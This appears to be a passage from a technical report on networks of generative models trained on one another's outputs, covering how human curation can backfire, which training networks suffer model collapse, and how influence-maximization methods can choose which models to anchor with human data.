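The reversal can also happen without this instability. An example invented for this report uses the same two equations, but with W = [[0, 0.8], [0.8, 0]] and a curated direction of (1, −1.5). The first number could represent accuracy, which is again the score, and the second could represent detail. People pick captions that are more accurate but less detailed, and the loss of detail is larger than the gain in accuracy. The image model draws less accurate pictures from less detailed captions, and the text model then learns from those pictures.

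The eigenvalues of W are now 0.8 and −0.8, so errors shrink by a fifth every round. The effect on the score at the stable point is (1 − 0.8 × 1.5)/(1 − 0.8²) = −0.2/0.36, or about −0.56. The table gives the text model's score when both systems start at zero with one unit of curation, and the models retrain in turn:

| Round | Published example | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1.14 | −0.20 |
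| 3 | 1.98 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −3.45 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 5.22 | 0.08 |
| 6 | −9.20 | −0.41 |
| 7 | 14.31 | −0.15 |
| Eventually | never settles | −0.56 |

A developer who measured the invented case after round 1, 3 or 5 would conclude that curation had helped. From round 6 on, the score stays below zero. If the image model's users also care about accuracy, they lose more than the text model's users do, because the image model's score falls by 1.56.

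The result depends on how tightly the models are coupled. At a coupling of 0.5 instead of 0.8, curation raises the text model's score by 0.33, and at two thirds it has no effect. The result also depends on how much detail the curators give up for accuracy. If they gave up only 1 unit of detail for each unit of accuracy, curation at a coupling of 0.8 would raise the score by 0.56. Clearer instructions to the same curators could therefore turn a loss into an equal gain, while more judgments under the old instructions would increase the loss.

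This case settles even though it doesn't meet the condition κ < 1, which is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. For linear systems of this kind, κ < 1 limits the coupling so much that a reversal is possible only if ρ is below 1/16, meaning that curation was pushing almost sideways to begin with. A large reversal therefore needs stronger coupling than the convergence theorem covers.

### Why the one-trait model cannot show this

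In the linear model of the four-model network, the stable point is a + Wa + W²a + ..., with one term for each number of links a trait can travel. The weights and the direct contributions from anchored models are never negative, so extra curation can only add to the sum. With two models and one trait, S₁ is the single number 1/(1 − w₁₂w₂₁), which is at least 1, so the loop can strengthen the effect but cannot reverse it.

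Adding more traits changes nothing as long as each one passes along the links separately. A reversal requires either that one trait affect another or that more of a trait in one model produce less of it in the next. The published example meets the second condition, with a negative weight of −9/7. The invented case has no negative weights, and its reversal comes from a side effect of the judgments that feeds back into the trait people wanted.

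The linear model also assumes that everyone wants the same trait. If model 2's users dislike what model 1's users like, curating model 1 harms model 2 through ordinary averaging alone.

### Experiments with numbers and colours

Zhang and colleagues first tested the formula on a system simple enough to solve exactly. Each model consists of 24 numbers in 12 pairs. Model 1 copies model 2 and adds the curated push, while model 2 shrinks each of model 1's pairs and rotates it by an angle between −80 and 85 degrees. The shrinking factors, which run from 0.08 to 0.95, are multiplied by a coupling strength between 0.05 and 1. No pair can grow, so this system settles. They ran it for 100 rounds with a curated share of 0.4.

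The formula matched the exact answer at every coupling strength. Extra curation of model 1 raised model 2's score at a coupling of 0.2 but lowered it at 0.9, while model 1's own score rose at both. Without the sensitivity matrices, curation appeared to help both models at every strength. The experiment therefore confirms that cross-influence can reverse in a system that settles, but it gives no example of a model harmed by its own curation.

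In that example, Zhang and colleagues trained two diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on 25,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs. One reward function favoured warm colours and the other cool ones. Each retraining round used 8,000 images per model, half real and half curated. To increase curation of the warm model, they added 2,000 curated images, which raised its curated share from 0.5 to 0.6. They compared the scores after 54 rounds, when both models had almost stopped changing.

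The six settings, A1 to A6, differ only in how much of each model's synthetic data comes from the other:

| Setting | Warm model's fraction from cool model | Cool model's fraction from warm model | Warm model's score after extra curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1 | rises |
| A2, A3 | up to 0.3 | at least 0.4 | rises |
| A4 | above 0.3 | below 0.4 | falls |
| A5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | rises |
| A6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | barely changes |

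In A1 the cool model learns only from real photographs and the warm model's images. It drifts towards warm colours, and extra curation of the warm model lowers the cool model's score further while raising the warm model's. In A4 the same curation has the opposite effects, lowering the warm model's score and raising the cool model's.

The experiment's design suggests a simple reason for the result in A4. The cross-model fraction also applies to the added images, so more than 600 of the 2,000 came from the cool model. Adding them also cut the warm model's share of real photographs from 50% to 40%. "More curation" here therefore partly means more data from a model with the opposite preference. A developer who bought judgments only on the warm model's own images would avoid that part of the effect, but not any part that returns through the cool model.

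In A6, where each model depends heavily on the other, neither produces many images that its users like. Zhang and colleagues explain that the warm model can't find enough warm images among the cool model's outputs. The warm images it does pass on score so low under the cool model's reward that the choice among them is nearly random. The colours swing back and forth in early rounds and end up close to those of real photographs.

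Two groups with opposite tastes can do better by curating one model together, and Falahati and colleagues bound the share of outputs that each group's favourites get. Suppose both groups choose from large pools and make equal numbers of picks, and each group's picks boost the other's favourites at most a fifth as much as its own. Then each group's favourites eventually make up between 37.5% and 62.5% of the outputs. In a case like A6, pooling the two budgets on one model might serve both groups better than spending them separately.

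### Effects that a test can miss

Curation can also change a model a great deal without changing its score. Zhang and colleagues call this preference domain mismatch. It occurs when the other model's data changes the model's behaviour on inputs that the evaluation doesn't include. For example, a model that learns from brightly coloured pictures of flowers may look unaffected if its users never ask for flowers.

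The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. One copy had to summarize long news articles in a single sentence, and the other had to paraphrase short texts. In an extreme version of the loop, each copy trained only on the other's data, with no real data. Each copy's score under its own reward function hardly changed on its own task's inputs but rose on the other task's inputs. The summarizer had learned to shorten short texts, but the skill carried over only weakly to long articles.

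The mathematical explanation is that the change in the score can't exceed the typical size of the reward multiplied by how much the parameter change alters the model's outputs on the test inputs. If the outputs on those inputs barely change, the score stays nearly flat, however far the parameters have moved. A measured influence of zero could therefore mean that two models are unconnected, or only that the test covered the wrong inputs. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as proof that synthetic data from the internet is safe.

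In their ICML summary, Zhang and colleagues list language models among the experiments supporting the analysis. But the language model test shows how an evaluation can hide an effect. It never varies the amount of curation, so a reversal in a language model has yet to be demonstrated.

### How much weight the results can bear

The colour rewards are artificial. They favour images dominated by a single strong colour, and by the late rounds many outputs were nearly uniform patches with no recognisable object. Zhang and colleagues describe these experiments as stress tests and existence proofs, and argue that one clear failure is enough to show that more curation doesn't always help. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes it does, but it doesn't establish how often reversals happen with the preferences of ordinary users, who rarely want exact opposites. Their realistic examples, such as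 helpfulness against harmlessness, show that preferences conflict in practice, but nobody has measured a reversal in these cases.

The theory also assumes that each model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has one lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Zhang and colleagues point out that the diffusion models settled anyway and that other researchers have begun to relax the assumption for single models, but they concede that relaxing it for linked models is hard. The influence formula depends less on convexity than the convergence theorem does, because it needs only a stable point where the matrices have inverses. Without convexity, however, there may be several such points, and the effect of curation could depend on which one the models reach. The formula is also exact only for very small changes in the curated share.

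The larger obstacle to using the formula is measurement. The matrices contain second derivatives of the loss, and for a model with half a billion parameters each would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximating the responses with small local perturbations. They present the results as a warning that curation may backfire, not as a precise forecast. If the results suggest that it will, they recommend adding real data, using less curated data from the other model, or cutting the link between the two. They acknowledge that accurate estimates for large models remain an open research problem, which is why they checked the formula on 24 numbers.

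A developer could measure the effect on the scores directly, without the matrices, by adding some curated data to one model, retraining both until they settle, and comparing the scores with those from a run without that data. This takes many rounds of retraining, since the effect in the invented case above has the wrong sign after one. People would also have to make about 5,000 judgments on each version to detect a change of two percentage points in a win rate near 50%, at two standard errors. At the earlier price of $1.30 per judgment, one such comparison costs about $13,000.

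Real data limits the damage, but it also limits how much curation can achieve. Zhang and colleagues prove that, above their real-data threshold, a model's score can be higher or lower than training on real data alone would give by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share.

### More than two models

Zhang and colleagues expect the framework to extend to larger networks, because each model's training data would still be a weighted mixture from different sources and the matrices would only need a block for every pair of models. They leave open how the pattern of links affects the result and what stable points a larger system can have. They suspect that reversals would become more pronounced, since an effect would have more indirect routes by which to return.

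Later work has not filled the gap. Wei and colleagues compare five studies of curated retraining, including their own, and only Zhang and colleagues' study involves more than one model.

Even for two models, the theory gives the effect of adding curated data to one but doesn't compare it with the effect of spending the same money on the other. A direct comparison would need one run without extra curation, plus one run per model in which only that model gets extra curation. That makes three runs for two models and 51 for 50 models. Each run would have to last until the whole network settles, and the results would hold only near the current mix of data. If two models' effects interact, measuring their combined effect would need another run, and 50 models form 1,225 pairs.

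## Many models and few sources of human data

For model collapse, one kind of failure, a map of the training links removes the need to test each model's influence separately. Wu and colleagues prove that the shape of the training network determines which models collapse, regardless of the exact share of data each link supplies, as long as no link's share shrinks toward zero. Their proof covers linear regression and a broad class of methods that choose the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data.

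They divide a model's error after some number of rounds by the error that the same method would have made with equally many samples of real data. They say the model collapses if this ratio grows without limit as the rounds continue.

### Which models collapse

A stable source is a node that nothing retrains, such as human data or a model trained once on real data and then frozen. Every other node is a learning model. A learning model is cut off if no path of training links leads to it from a stable source. Every cut-off model collapses, and so does every model downstream of one, even if it also receives human data. All other learning models avoid collapse.

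A learning model avoids collapse if and only if at least one stable source reaches it and at least one reaches each learning model upstream of it. When every model in a network passes this test, the linear model's condition for a unique stable point also holds.

The theorem assumes that each link supplies at least some minimum share of the student's data in every round, and that training sets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The guarantee against collapse also requires that the models would do about equally well if they all trained on real data. If one teacher is far worse than the others, perhaps because it had very few examples, its students can collapse however the models are linked.

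### Why errors build up or fade

In linear regression, each model's new estimate is a weighted average of its sources' previous estimates plus fresh sampling noise:

β_t = T_t β_(t−1) + v_t

β_t contains the parameters of all the models after round t, T_t contains the averaging weights, and v_t is the noise. The noise from an early round passes through every later averaging step. In a cut-off group, all the weight leads back into the group, so old noise never fades and each round adds more. A stable source adds no new noise, and any weight that reaches it stops carrying old noise. Suppose every link carries at least a share α of the weight and no model is more than T₀ links from its nearest stable source. Then at most 1 − α^T₀ of the weight on old noise survives every T₀ rounds, so the total noise stays finite.

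A model that estimates a single average shows the difference in numbers. Let E be its squared error, with 1 as the error from one training run on real data. If a share h of its data is human and the rest is its own output, then each round gives:

E_new = (1 − h)² × E + 1

| Human share | Error after 50 rounds | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | grows without limit |
| 1% | 32 | 50 |
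| 10% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A model with 1% human data counts as safe under the theorem, but after 50 rounds its error is still more than half that of a model with no human data.

### Two networks that fail

In Wu and colleagues' first example, a network has five nodes, one for human data and four for models. Models X, Y and Z distill only from one another, while M trains on human data and Z's outputs. X, Y and Z collapse because they receive no human data. M also collapses, however large its share of human data, because a fixed share of its training data keeps coming from Z. Theory about single models misses this case, since enough human data usually protects a model whose only other training source is its own outputs.

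M's share of human data affects how fast it fails. In the single-average version, if X, Y and Z each learn equally from the other two, their error after 50 rounds is about 18. M's error is then about 5.4 if half of its data is human, but only 1.2 if 90% is. At 90%, M's error would take about 300 rounds to double, which is slow enough that a developer could reasonably ignore the collapse.

The second example starts with a frozen model, A, and a model B that distills from it. Three more models, C, D and E, learn from A and B directly or through one another, and C also trains on human data. At this stage, none of the models collapse. Then A's developer starts retraining it on B's outputs. A and B now learn only from each other, so both are cut off, and C, D and E are all downstream of them. That one added link makes all five models collapse, including C, because it removes a stable source and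 creates a closed loop. If A also trained on a constant share of human data, then by the theorem the same link would not cause any collapse.

### Simulations and image tests

Wu and colleagues simulated the second example with linear regression, logistic regression (which predicts yes-or-no outcomes) and a model with a non-convex loss. Each link carried 1,000 samples per round for 50 rounds, and they averaged the results over 1,000 trials. Every error ratio stayed below 5 until they added the link, after which the ratios rose roughly linearly, passing 10 within a few rounds and exceeding 80 in the worst case. In another simulated network, a model that learned from both a healthy model and a cut-off one also got steadily worse, but more slowly than the cut-off models.

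They then repeated the second example with generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each link carried 5,000 images. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Without the added link, the models' scores relative to the benchmark improved at first and then levelled off, but with it they kept getting worse. The theorem doesn't cover this measure, because the generators don't train to minimize it, so the agreement suggests that the pattern extends beyond the theory. However, this experiment compared only one pair of networks, and none of these tests used a language model.

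The number of rounds also limits how much the result matters in practice. Wu and colleagues give the series from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as an example of models that descend from one another, and at that pace 50 rounds would take decades. Their theory implies that after any fixed number of rounds, enough data per round makes every model accurate, including those that would eventually collapse. Collapse is a greater concern for small models that are retrained every few weeks on modest datasets.

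### A coverage rule for the budget

Wu and colleagues don't discuss how to allocate oversight, so the following rule is a deduction from their theorem. It finds the smallest set of anchored models that prevents collapse everywhere:

1. Sort the models into groups, so that within each group every model can reach every other along training links. A model that belongs to no loop with others is a group of one.
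2. Mark each group that receives nothing from outside and contains no stable source.
3. Anchor one model in each marked group.

The rule works because tracing a cut-off model's sources backwards always leads to a marked group. Anchoring one member of that group gives the whole group, and every model downstream of it, a path from a stable source. Each marked group needs at least one anchor of its own because an anchor outside the group can't reach it.

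An alternative is to anchor the models with the most students. In an invented network of seven models without human data, G trains on J, K and L, all three train on G, and K and L also train on J. P and Q train only on each other. R trains on G and P. G has the most students, with four, followed by J with three and P with two.

| Anchored models | Models that avoid collapse |
|---|---|
| G | 4 of 7 |
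| P | 2 of 7 |
| G and J (most students) | 4 of 7 |
| G and P (coverage rule) | 7 of 7 |

J adds nothing once people have anchored G, because both belong to the same group. G and P together save one more model than the total they save separately, because R needs both. The greedy method adds one anchor at a time and relies on diminishing returns, which don't hold here.

If every model already keeps a constant share of human data, no group is marked and the rule requires no anchors, so it doesn't help decide where to use judgments.

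Even where the rule requires an anchor, human judgments may not be the best way to provide it. Freezing one model in the group would meet the condition, and so would keeping a constant share of existing human text in one model's training data. Curation, in which people choose among a model's own outputs, is a less certain remedy because it adds no real data, and a curated model counts as a stable source only if the judgments hold it fixed. A developer with old human data should probably use it to guard against collapse and save human judgments for problems that the data can't fix.

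The timing of an anchor may matter more than the equations suggest. In linear regression, a late anchor eventually works as well as an early one, because old errors fade once a stable source has influence. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, by contrast, argues that a generative model can hardly ever recover after collapsing. The difference may be because a model that has lost rare material can regain it only from a source that still has it. It is therefore safer to place the anchor before the loop starts.

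### Which model in a group

The coverage rule treats all members of a marked group as equal, but the errors that remain can differ a lot depending on which member is anchored. Suppose four small models train only on a hub, and the hub trains equally on all four. Anchoring either the hub or one small model prevents collapse. In the single-average version, anchoring the hub at the correct value leaves each small model with an error of 1. Anchoring one small model instead leaves the hub with an error of 2.7 and the other three small models with errors of 3.7.

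*Joint Centrality Distinguishes Optimal Leaders in Noisy Networks* (2014) addresses a similar choice in a noisy network where a few agents, the leaders, can measure an outside signal directly and the rest must track it through them. The paper proves that the best single leader is the one with the highest information centrality, a score based on all the paths between a node and the others. The best set of several leaders balances high centrality against coverage of the network. For model networks, this suggests using connections to choose within a group but not between groups.

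For more complicated models, a path from human data may not be enough. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies networks in which every model has its own real data. Each model i has an amplification factor β_i, which measures how strongly its retraining magnifies a disturbance from synthetic data. The matrix D has entries β_i × w_ij, where w_ij is here the share of i's synthetic data that comes from model j. Retraining settles near a stable point if D's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor, is below 1.

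A loop's gain is the geometric mean of the entries of D along it, and this growth factor is at least as large as the highest gain. A single strongly amplifying loop can therefore void the guarantee for the whole network. In the simplest case, where all the models fit the same data perfectly and their losses curve equally in every direction, β_i is the synthetic share of the training data. Any human data then keeps β_i below 1, which agrees with Wu and colleagues, but it can exceed 1 when the fit is worse. Giving more human data to a model in a loop lowers the loop's gain, so the loop with the highest gain is a reasonable place to start.

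Wu and colleagues assume that all the models are trained to estimate the same target population, and they define collapse as failing to do so. These results don't address preferences, because models curated for conflicting preferences have no shared target. In the linear model, a frozen model with a harmful behavior could also serve as a stable source, and its students could then keep that behavior indefinitely without collapsing.

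### What models gain from one another

Training on other models' outputs can also help. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, extend their earlier experiments to larger models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, on science questions and another on school mathematics. Over eight generations, each copy trained on a mix of human data and outputs pooled equally from both copies. Half of the human data came from the copy's own task and half from public books. The table gives the loss on each task, where lower is better:

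| Model and task | At the start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Science model on maths | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Maths model on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

With half synthetic data, each model improved a lot on the other's task and barely got worse at its own. With only synthetic data, the pair was cut off from human data, and both models got worse at their own tasks. The decline was greater in a one-billion-parameter version that ran for 15 generations, where the maths model's loss on maths rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

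The gains may overstate how much models can learn from synthetic text alone. Vu and colleagues generated the text by giving each model prompts from its private dataset, so the models may have passed each other some human-written material along with their answers. The researchers also conclude that an even split works best, both between human and synthetic data and between private and public human data. Their results for the one-billion-parameter models don't quite support the even split between private and public data, because replacing the public books with more private data lowered the loss by a further 0.1 on all four combinations of model and task.

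### Growing similarity

The same exchange made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues converted the models' answers into vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Over 15 generations, similarity on science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was synthetic, but fell to 0.70 when none was. On public text it rose from 0.50 to 0.64, but it reached 0.59 even without the exchange, presumably because both models trained on the same books. Wei and colleagues' network theory also predicts that models draw closer together as they train on one another's data, by an amount that depends on the links between them.

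Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, found that models' answers converged without retraining. They put 20 human posts about cryptocurrency into a shared pool. In each round, three models from American, Chinese and French companies read a random half of the pool and answered a question about Bitcoin's prospects in one sentence. One answer from each model then joined the pool. After 60 rounds, human posts made up 10% of the pool, and a measure of the distance between the models' average answers had fallen from over 20 to about 5. At first, one model expected a stable price near $30,000, while another pointed to adoption by companies such as PayPal and Tesla. By the end, all three predicted growing adoption alongside volatility and security concerns, in almost the same words.

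Wang and colleagues say this convergence is neither good nor bad in itself. The experiment also increased the number of posts each model read, from ten in the first round to about a hundred in the last. Larger samples from the same pool would make their answers more alike even if people had written every post.

If a whole group of models distills from one anchored model, its good behaviour spreads widely, but so do any faults that its curators missed. Comparing the group's models would be a poor way to find those faults, because the models would share them.

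One way to preserve differences is to divide the human data among several models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. After each round they pooled the models' outputs, shuffled them and divided them up again for retraining. With 125-million-parameter models, using a single model was best only when there were fewer than four rounds. Over ten rounds, four models had the best average performance, and sixteen started badly but improved. Dividing the data still helped when a tenth of the training text in every round was original Wikipedia text.

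The theorem doesn't predict this benefit. None of these groups gets fresh human text, so all of them are cut off, however many models they contain. Splitting the data doesn't slow the decay in the single-average version either. Each of K models trained on 1/K of the data has K times the noise, and averaging their outputs only cancels that increase. Hodel and West suggest that dissimilar models correct one another's errors. Part of the benefit may simply come from less training. Each of the sixteen models made the same number of passes through a sixteenth of the text, so it took far fewer training steps per round and probably stayed closer to its original, human-trained state.

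## Choosing models that spread a wanted behaviour

The coverage rule can't rank models that all keep a constant share of human data, so we need another way to decide which of them to curate to spread the preferred behaviour furthest. Marketing researchers faced a similar problem in deciding which customers should get free samples to generate the most sales by word of mouth. In the mathematical version, called influence maximization, the task is to choose k nodes in a network so that a behaviour started there reaches as many others as possible. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) gave the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee.

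### Two models of spread

Kempe and colleagues call a node active if it has adopted the behaviour and inactive if it hasn't. In the basic versions of their two main models, an active node stays active permanently.

In the independent cascade model, a newly active node has one chance to activate each inactive neighbour, with a fixed probability of success for each link.

In the linear threshold model, each node has a random threshold between 0 and 1 and a weight for each of its neighbours, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The node becomes active once the total weight of its active neighbours reaches the threshold. The thresholds are random because we don't know how easily each person can be persuaded.

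The influence of a starting set is the expected number of active nodes at the end, including the starting set itself.

### Why the exact problem is hard

There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten models out of fifty. Kempe and colleagues prove that influence maximization is NP-hard in both models of spread, so no method can find the best group quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For the cascade, the proof uses set cover, a well-known hard problem that asks whether some k sets from a list together contain every element. The proof creates a node for each set and each element, and each set's node activates the nodes for its elements with certainty. A fast way to find the k most influential nodes would then also solve set cover.

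Greedy selection avoids checking every possible set of k models. It picks the best single model, then the model that adds most to the first, and so on until it has k. Choosing ten models out of fifty this way takes 455 evaluations.

Its guarantee depends on submodularity, the formal name for diminishing returns. A function f of the chosen set is submodular if, whenever S is part of a larger set S′ and v is another node,

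f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(S′ ∪ {v}) − f(S′)

Suppose also that adding a node never lowers f and that the empty set scores zero. Then adding the best set of k nodes to the current set would raise its score to at least the optimum. By diminishing returns, at least one of those nodes would close at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. So greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%, for any k. The guarantee is 75% for two nodes and 65% for ten. Kempe and colleagues credit this theorem to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, and themselves showed that influence is submodular.

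For the cascade, they imagine flipping the coin for every link in advance and keeping only the links that succeed. A node becomes active exactly when a path of kept links leads to it from the starting set. A new starting node adds only the nodes that the others don't already reach, so it adds no more to a larger starting set than to a smaller one contained in it. Averaging over all the coin flips preserves this property. The threshold model works the same way if each node keeps at most one incoming link, chosen with probability equal to the link's weight.

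### The co-authorship test

Kempe and colleagues tested greedy choice on a network of 10,748 physicists, in which about 53,000 pairs were linked by joint papers. They based the threshold weights on the number of joint papers and estimated the influence of each starting set from 10,000 simulations. With up to 30 starting nodes in the threshold model, greedy choice activated about 18% more physicists than choosing those with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else.

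Both simpler rules tend to pick researchers who are close together in the network and reach the same colleagues. This overlap was more obvious in a cascade where each joint paper gave a 10% chance of activation. The first well-chosen researcher activated almost a quarter of the network, and after that the two rules added almost nothing. With more than 12 starting researchers, random choice did better than either rule.

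The network was too large to compute the best set, so these margins compare greedy choice only with simpler rules. The link strengths were also assumed rather than measured from who had influenced whom.

### Why retraining is closer to averaging

A basic cascade runs once and leaves each node either active or inactive. But a model that is retrained regularly can show a behaviour to some degree, and can lose it when its training mix changes. Gionis and colleagues reject cascades as a model of opinions on similar grounds: opinions take values along a range, and people keep influencing one another until their opinions settle.

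In the four-model network, the scores of T, A, B and D add up to 2.46 while T is anchored. If people stop curating T and all four models keep retraining, the total falls to 1.52 after one round, 0.68 after two and 0.23 after three. In a basic cascade, by contrast, every model that had become active would have stayed active.

Kempe and colleagues also study a version of the threshold model in which nodes draw new thresholds every round and can become inactive again. A node's chance of being active is then the weighted average of its neighbours' chances in the previous round, as in the linear model. The greedy guarantee still holds if the goal is to maximise the total number of active rounds across all nodes, and it covers choosing when to intervene as well as where.

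The voter model, which Shirzadi and colleagues describe, leads to the same equation. In every round, each person adopts the opinion of one randomly drawn neighbour. In *Binary Opinion Dynamics with Stubborn Agents*, Yildiz and colleagues (2013) added stubborn agents, who never change their minds, and asked where to place a fixed number of them to shift the expected opinion most. An anchored model corresponds to a stubborn agent.

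A cascade may still better describe a student that trains once and is then frozen, or a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as a hidden backdoor.

### A short proof for the linear model

Gionis and colleagues study which k people's expressed opinions to hold at 1 so that the total opinion is as high as possible. They prove that finding the best k people is NP-hard, but that the total is a submodular function of the set chosen. The backward walk from the four-model example gives a short proof of submodularity for model networks.

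A walk from model i follows the training links back until it reaches human text, passing through any anchors on the way. If people anchor a set S of models, the score x_i is the probability that this walk visits S, because a walk that stopped at anchors would stop at the first one it met. Adding a model v to S raises the score only through walks that visit v and miss S. As S grows, the set of walks that miss it can only shrink or stay the same, so the gain from adding v can't increase. This holds for every starting model and therefore for the sum of their scores, even if the sum weights each model by how much people use it.

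The argument also holds when curated data makes up only a share c of a chosen model's training mix. The walk is then caught with probability c each time it visits that model, and a larger set of chosen models still leaves fewer uncaught walks. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) proves a similar result for stubborn agents that people follow alongside their other contacts. It also shows that the expected end state doesn't depend on how strongly each person reacts to new posts, even if those reactions weaken over time, as long as they don't weaken too quickly. By analogy, a model that changes little at each retraining should reach the same score as one that changes a lot, but later.

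In this model, returns diminish because anchored models can duplicate each other's effect, which happens only when one is upstream of another. Two anchored teachers of the same student don't duplicate each other, because they supply different parts of its training mix. This may partly explain why simple rules did well in Gionis and colleagues' tests on three small networks, including one of 34 karate club members and one of 62 dolphins. Greedy choice did best, but choosing the individuals with the most links came close, and a variant that ignored links to individuals already chosen also did well. Greedy choice was too slow to run on their two larger networks, so they compared only the simpler rules there.

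Greedy choice can still go wrong when the best single model to anchor learns from two models that would make a better pair. Suppose a hub learns half from model P and half from model Q and supplies 90% of the text for four students. P and Q each also supply 90% of the text for one student of their own, and all the remaining text comes from people. Greedy choice anchors the hub first, because that gives a total of 4.6 against 4.2 for P or Q. Adding P then brings the total to 6.5. Anchoring P and Q instead would give 8.4, because together they raise the hub to 1 without anyone curating it. Greedy choice therefore gets 77% of the optimum, just above the guaranteed 75%.

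### The best choices in the four-model example

The table covers the four-model network, in which T teaches A and B, A also teaches B, and B teaches D. It shows the total score from anchoring each model alone and the gain from adding it later. The last column shows how much the total rises per unit of curated share when the share is very small.

| Model | Anchored alone | Gain after T | Gain after T and B | Very small curated share |
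|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | **2.46** | – | – | **2.62** |
| B | 1.80 | **0.94** | – | 1.80 |
| A | 1.69 | 0.62 | **0.40** | 1.80 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Greedy selection picks T, then B, then A. Checking every pair and triple confirms that T and B are the best pair and that T, B and A are the best triple. A and B are almost equally good on their own, but 60% of A's training text comes from T, so anchoring A as well as T duplicates more of the effect. Once T is anchored, B starts lower than A, at 0.48, and anchoring B also raises D.

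Ranking models by their number of students would give a different order. T and A each have two students, B has one and D has none, so A would rank above B. But this count doesn't account for how much of each student's text a model supplies. B supplies 80% of D's text, while A supplies only 10% of T's and 30% of B's.

The numbers for a very small curated share differ because of the loop between T and A. A small push on T returns through A with 6% of its strength, then returns again, and the repeated returns multiply its effect by 1/0.94. An anchored model is already at 1, so the returning influence has no effect on it. This is why A and B tie at 1.80 when curation is slight but B leads when people fix the model completely. B is already ahead once the curated share exceeds about 2%.

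Hunter and Zaman use the same correction in a score called harmonic influence centrality, which measures how far the average opinion moves when one person's opinion switches from 0 to 1 and stays there. They use it to shortlist candidates for greedy selection in Twitter networks of tens of thousands of people. In *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, Boudourides (2026) calculates the effect of each possible source on every other node. When all nodes are equally open to influence, his scores are directly related to Katz centrality, which counts all the routes out of a node and discounts longer ones. That condition fails in the four-model network, where T takes 10% of its text from other models and D takes 80%.

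Developers can also select the human text that a model learns from, instead of curating its outputs. If all of T's human text showed the wanted trait and no other source did, the total would be 2.36, compared with 0.72 for A's or B's alone and 0.20 for D's. T's human text therefore accounts for 59% of what the network could gain from better human data. Gionis and colleagues prove that position makes no difference to the corresponding choice among people when links are equally strong in both directions, but training links are usually stronger in one direction.

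### What each choice costs

The ranking so far assumes that every model needs the same amount of human oversight to anchor. Anchoring T produces 1.37 times as much of the wanted behaviour as anchoring B, so anchoring B is a better use of oversight if T needs more than 1.37 times as much of it.

Widely copied teachers may cost far more than that. Suppose T trains on a million examples and A, B and D on 52,000 each. At the earlier price, curating a twentieth of each training set would cost:

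| Curated models | Judgments | Cost | Rise in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 50,000 | $65,000 | 0.13 |
| A, B and D | 7,800 | about $10,000 | 0.23 |

The three students together give a larger rise for less than a sixth of the money. T would be the better choice if it had a training set of similar size, or if many more students learned from it.

Choosing the model with the largest gain per dollar at each step can also go wrong. Suppose the budget is exactly $65,000 and the only alternative to T is a tiny model that costs $100 to curate and adds 0.001. The tiny model has the larger gain per dollar, but choosing it leaves too little money for T. Comparing the final selection with the best single model within the budget, and keeping whichever has the larger gain, avoids this mistake.

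### Spreading the budget over many models

A developer can partly anchor more models instead of fully anchoring a few. Kempe and colleagues consider a marketer who divides a budget among several actions, each of which raises some people's chances of adopting a product. Their method splits the budget into small slices and gives each slice to the action that currently adds the most. If extra spending on any action has diminishing returns, the method's guaranteed share of the best possible result approaches 63% as the slices get smaller.

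*Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2020) studies a planner who can adjust each person's incentives by a different amount. The cost of an adjustment grows with the square of its size, so many small adjustments cost less than one large adjustment of the same total size. The paper breaks the network down into principal components, which are independent patterns of influence. When people's efforts reinforce one another, the best plan puts most weight on the patterns that the network amplifies most. With a large enough budget, the best plan follows a single pattern almost completely.

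Their main analysis assumes that links are equally strong in both directions, so it doesn't carry over directly to training links. But in the linear model, under the same cost rule, if the goal is to raise the average score and the curated shares are small, the best share for each model is proportional to its score in the last column of the four-model table. T gets 36% of the total curated share, A and B get 25% each, and D gets 14%. For the same cost, this raises the total score 45% more than curating T alone.

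The advantage of spreading the budget comes entirely from the assumption about how much oversight curation takes. If each unit of curated share takes the same amount of oversight in every model, the whole budget should go to T. As in the two-answer example of a single model, spreading the budget suits a behaviour that is already common. For a rare behaviour, curation has increasing returns at first, and neither the slicing guarantee nor the assumption that oversight grows quadratically with curated share applies.

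### Where the guarantee fails

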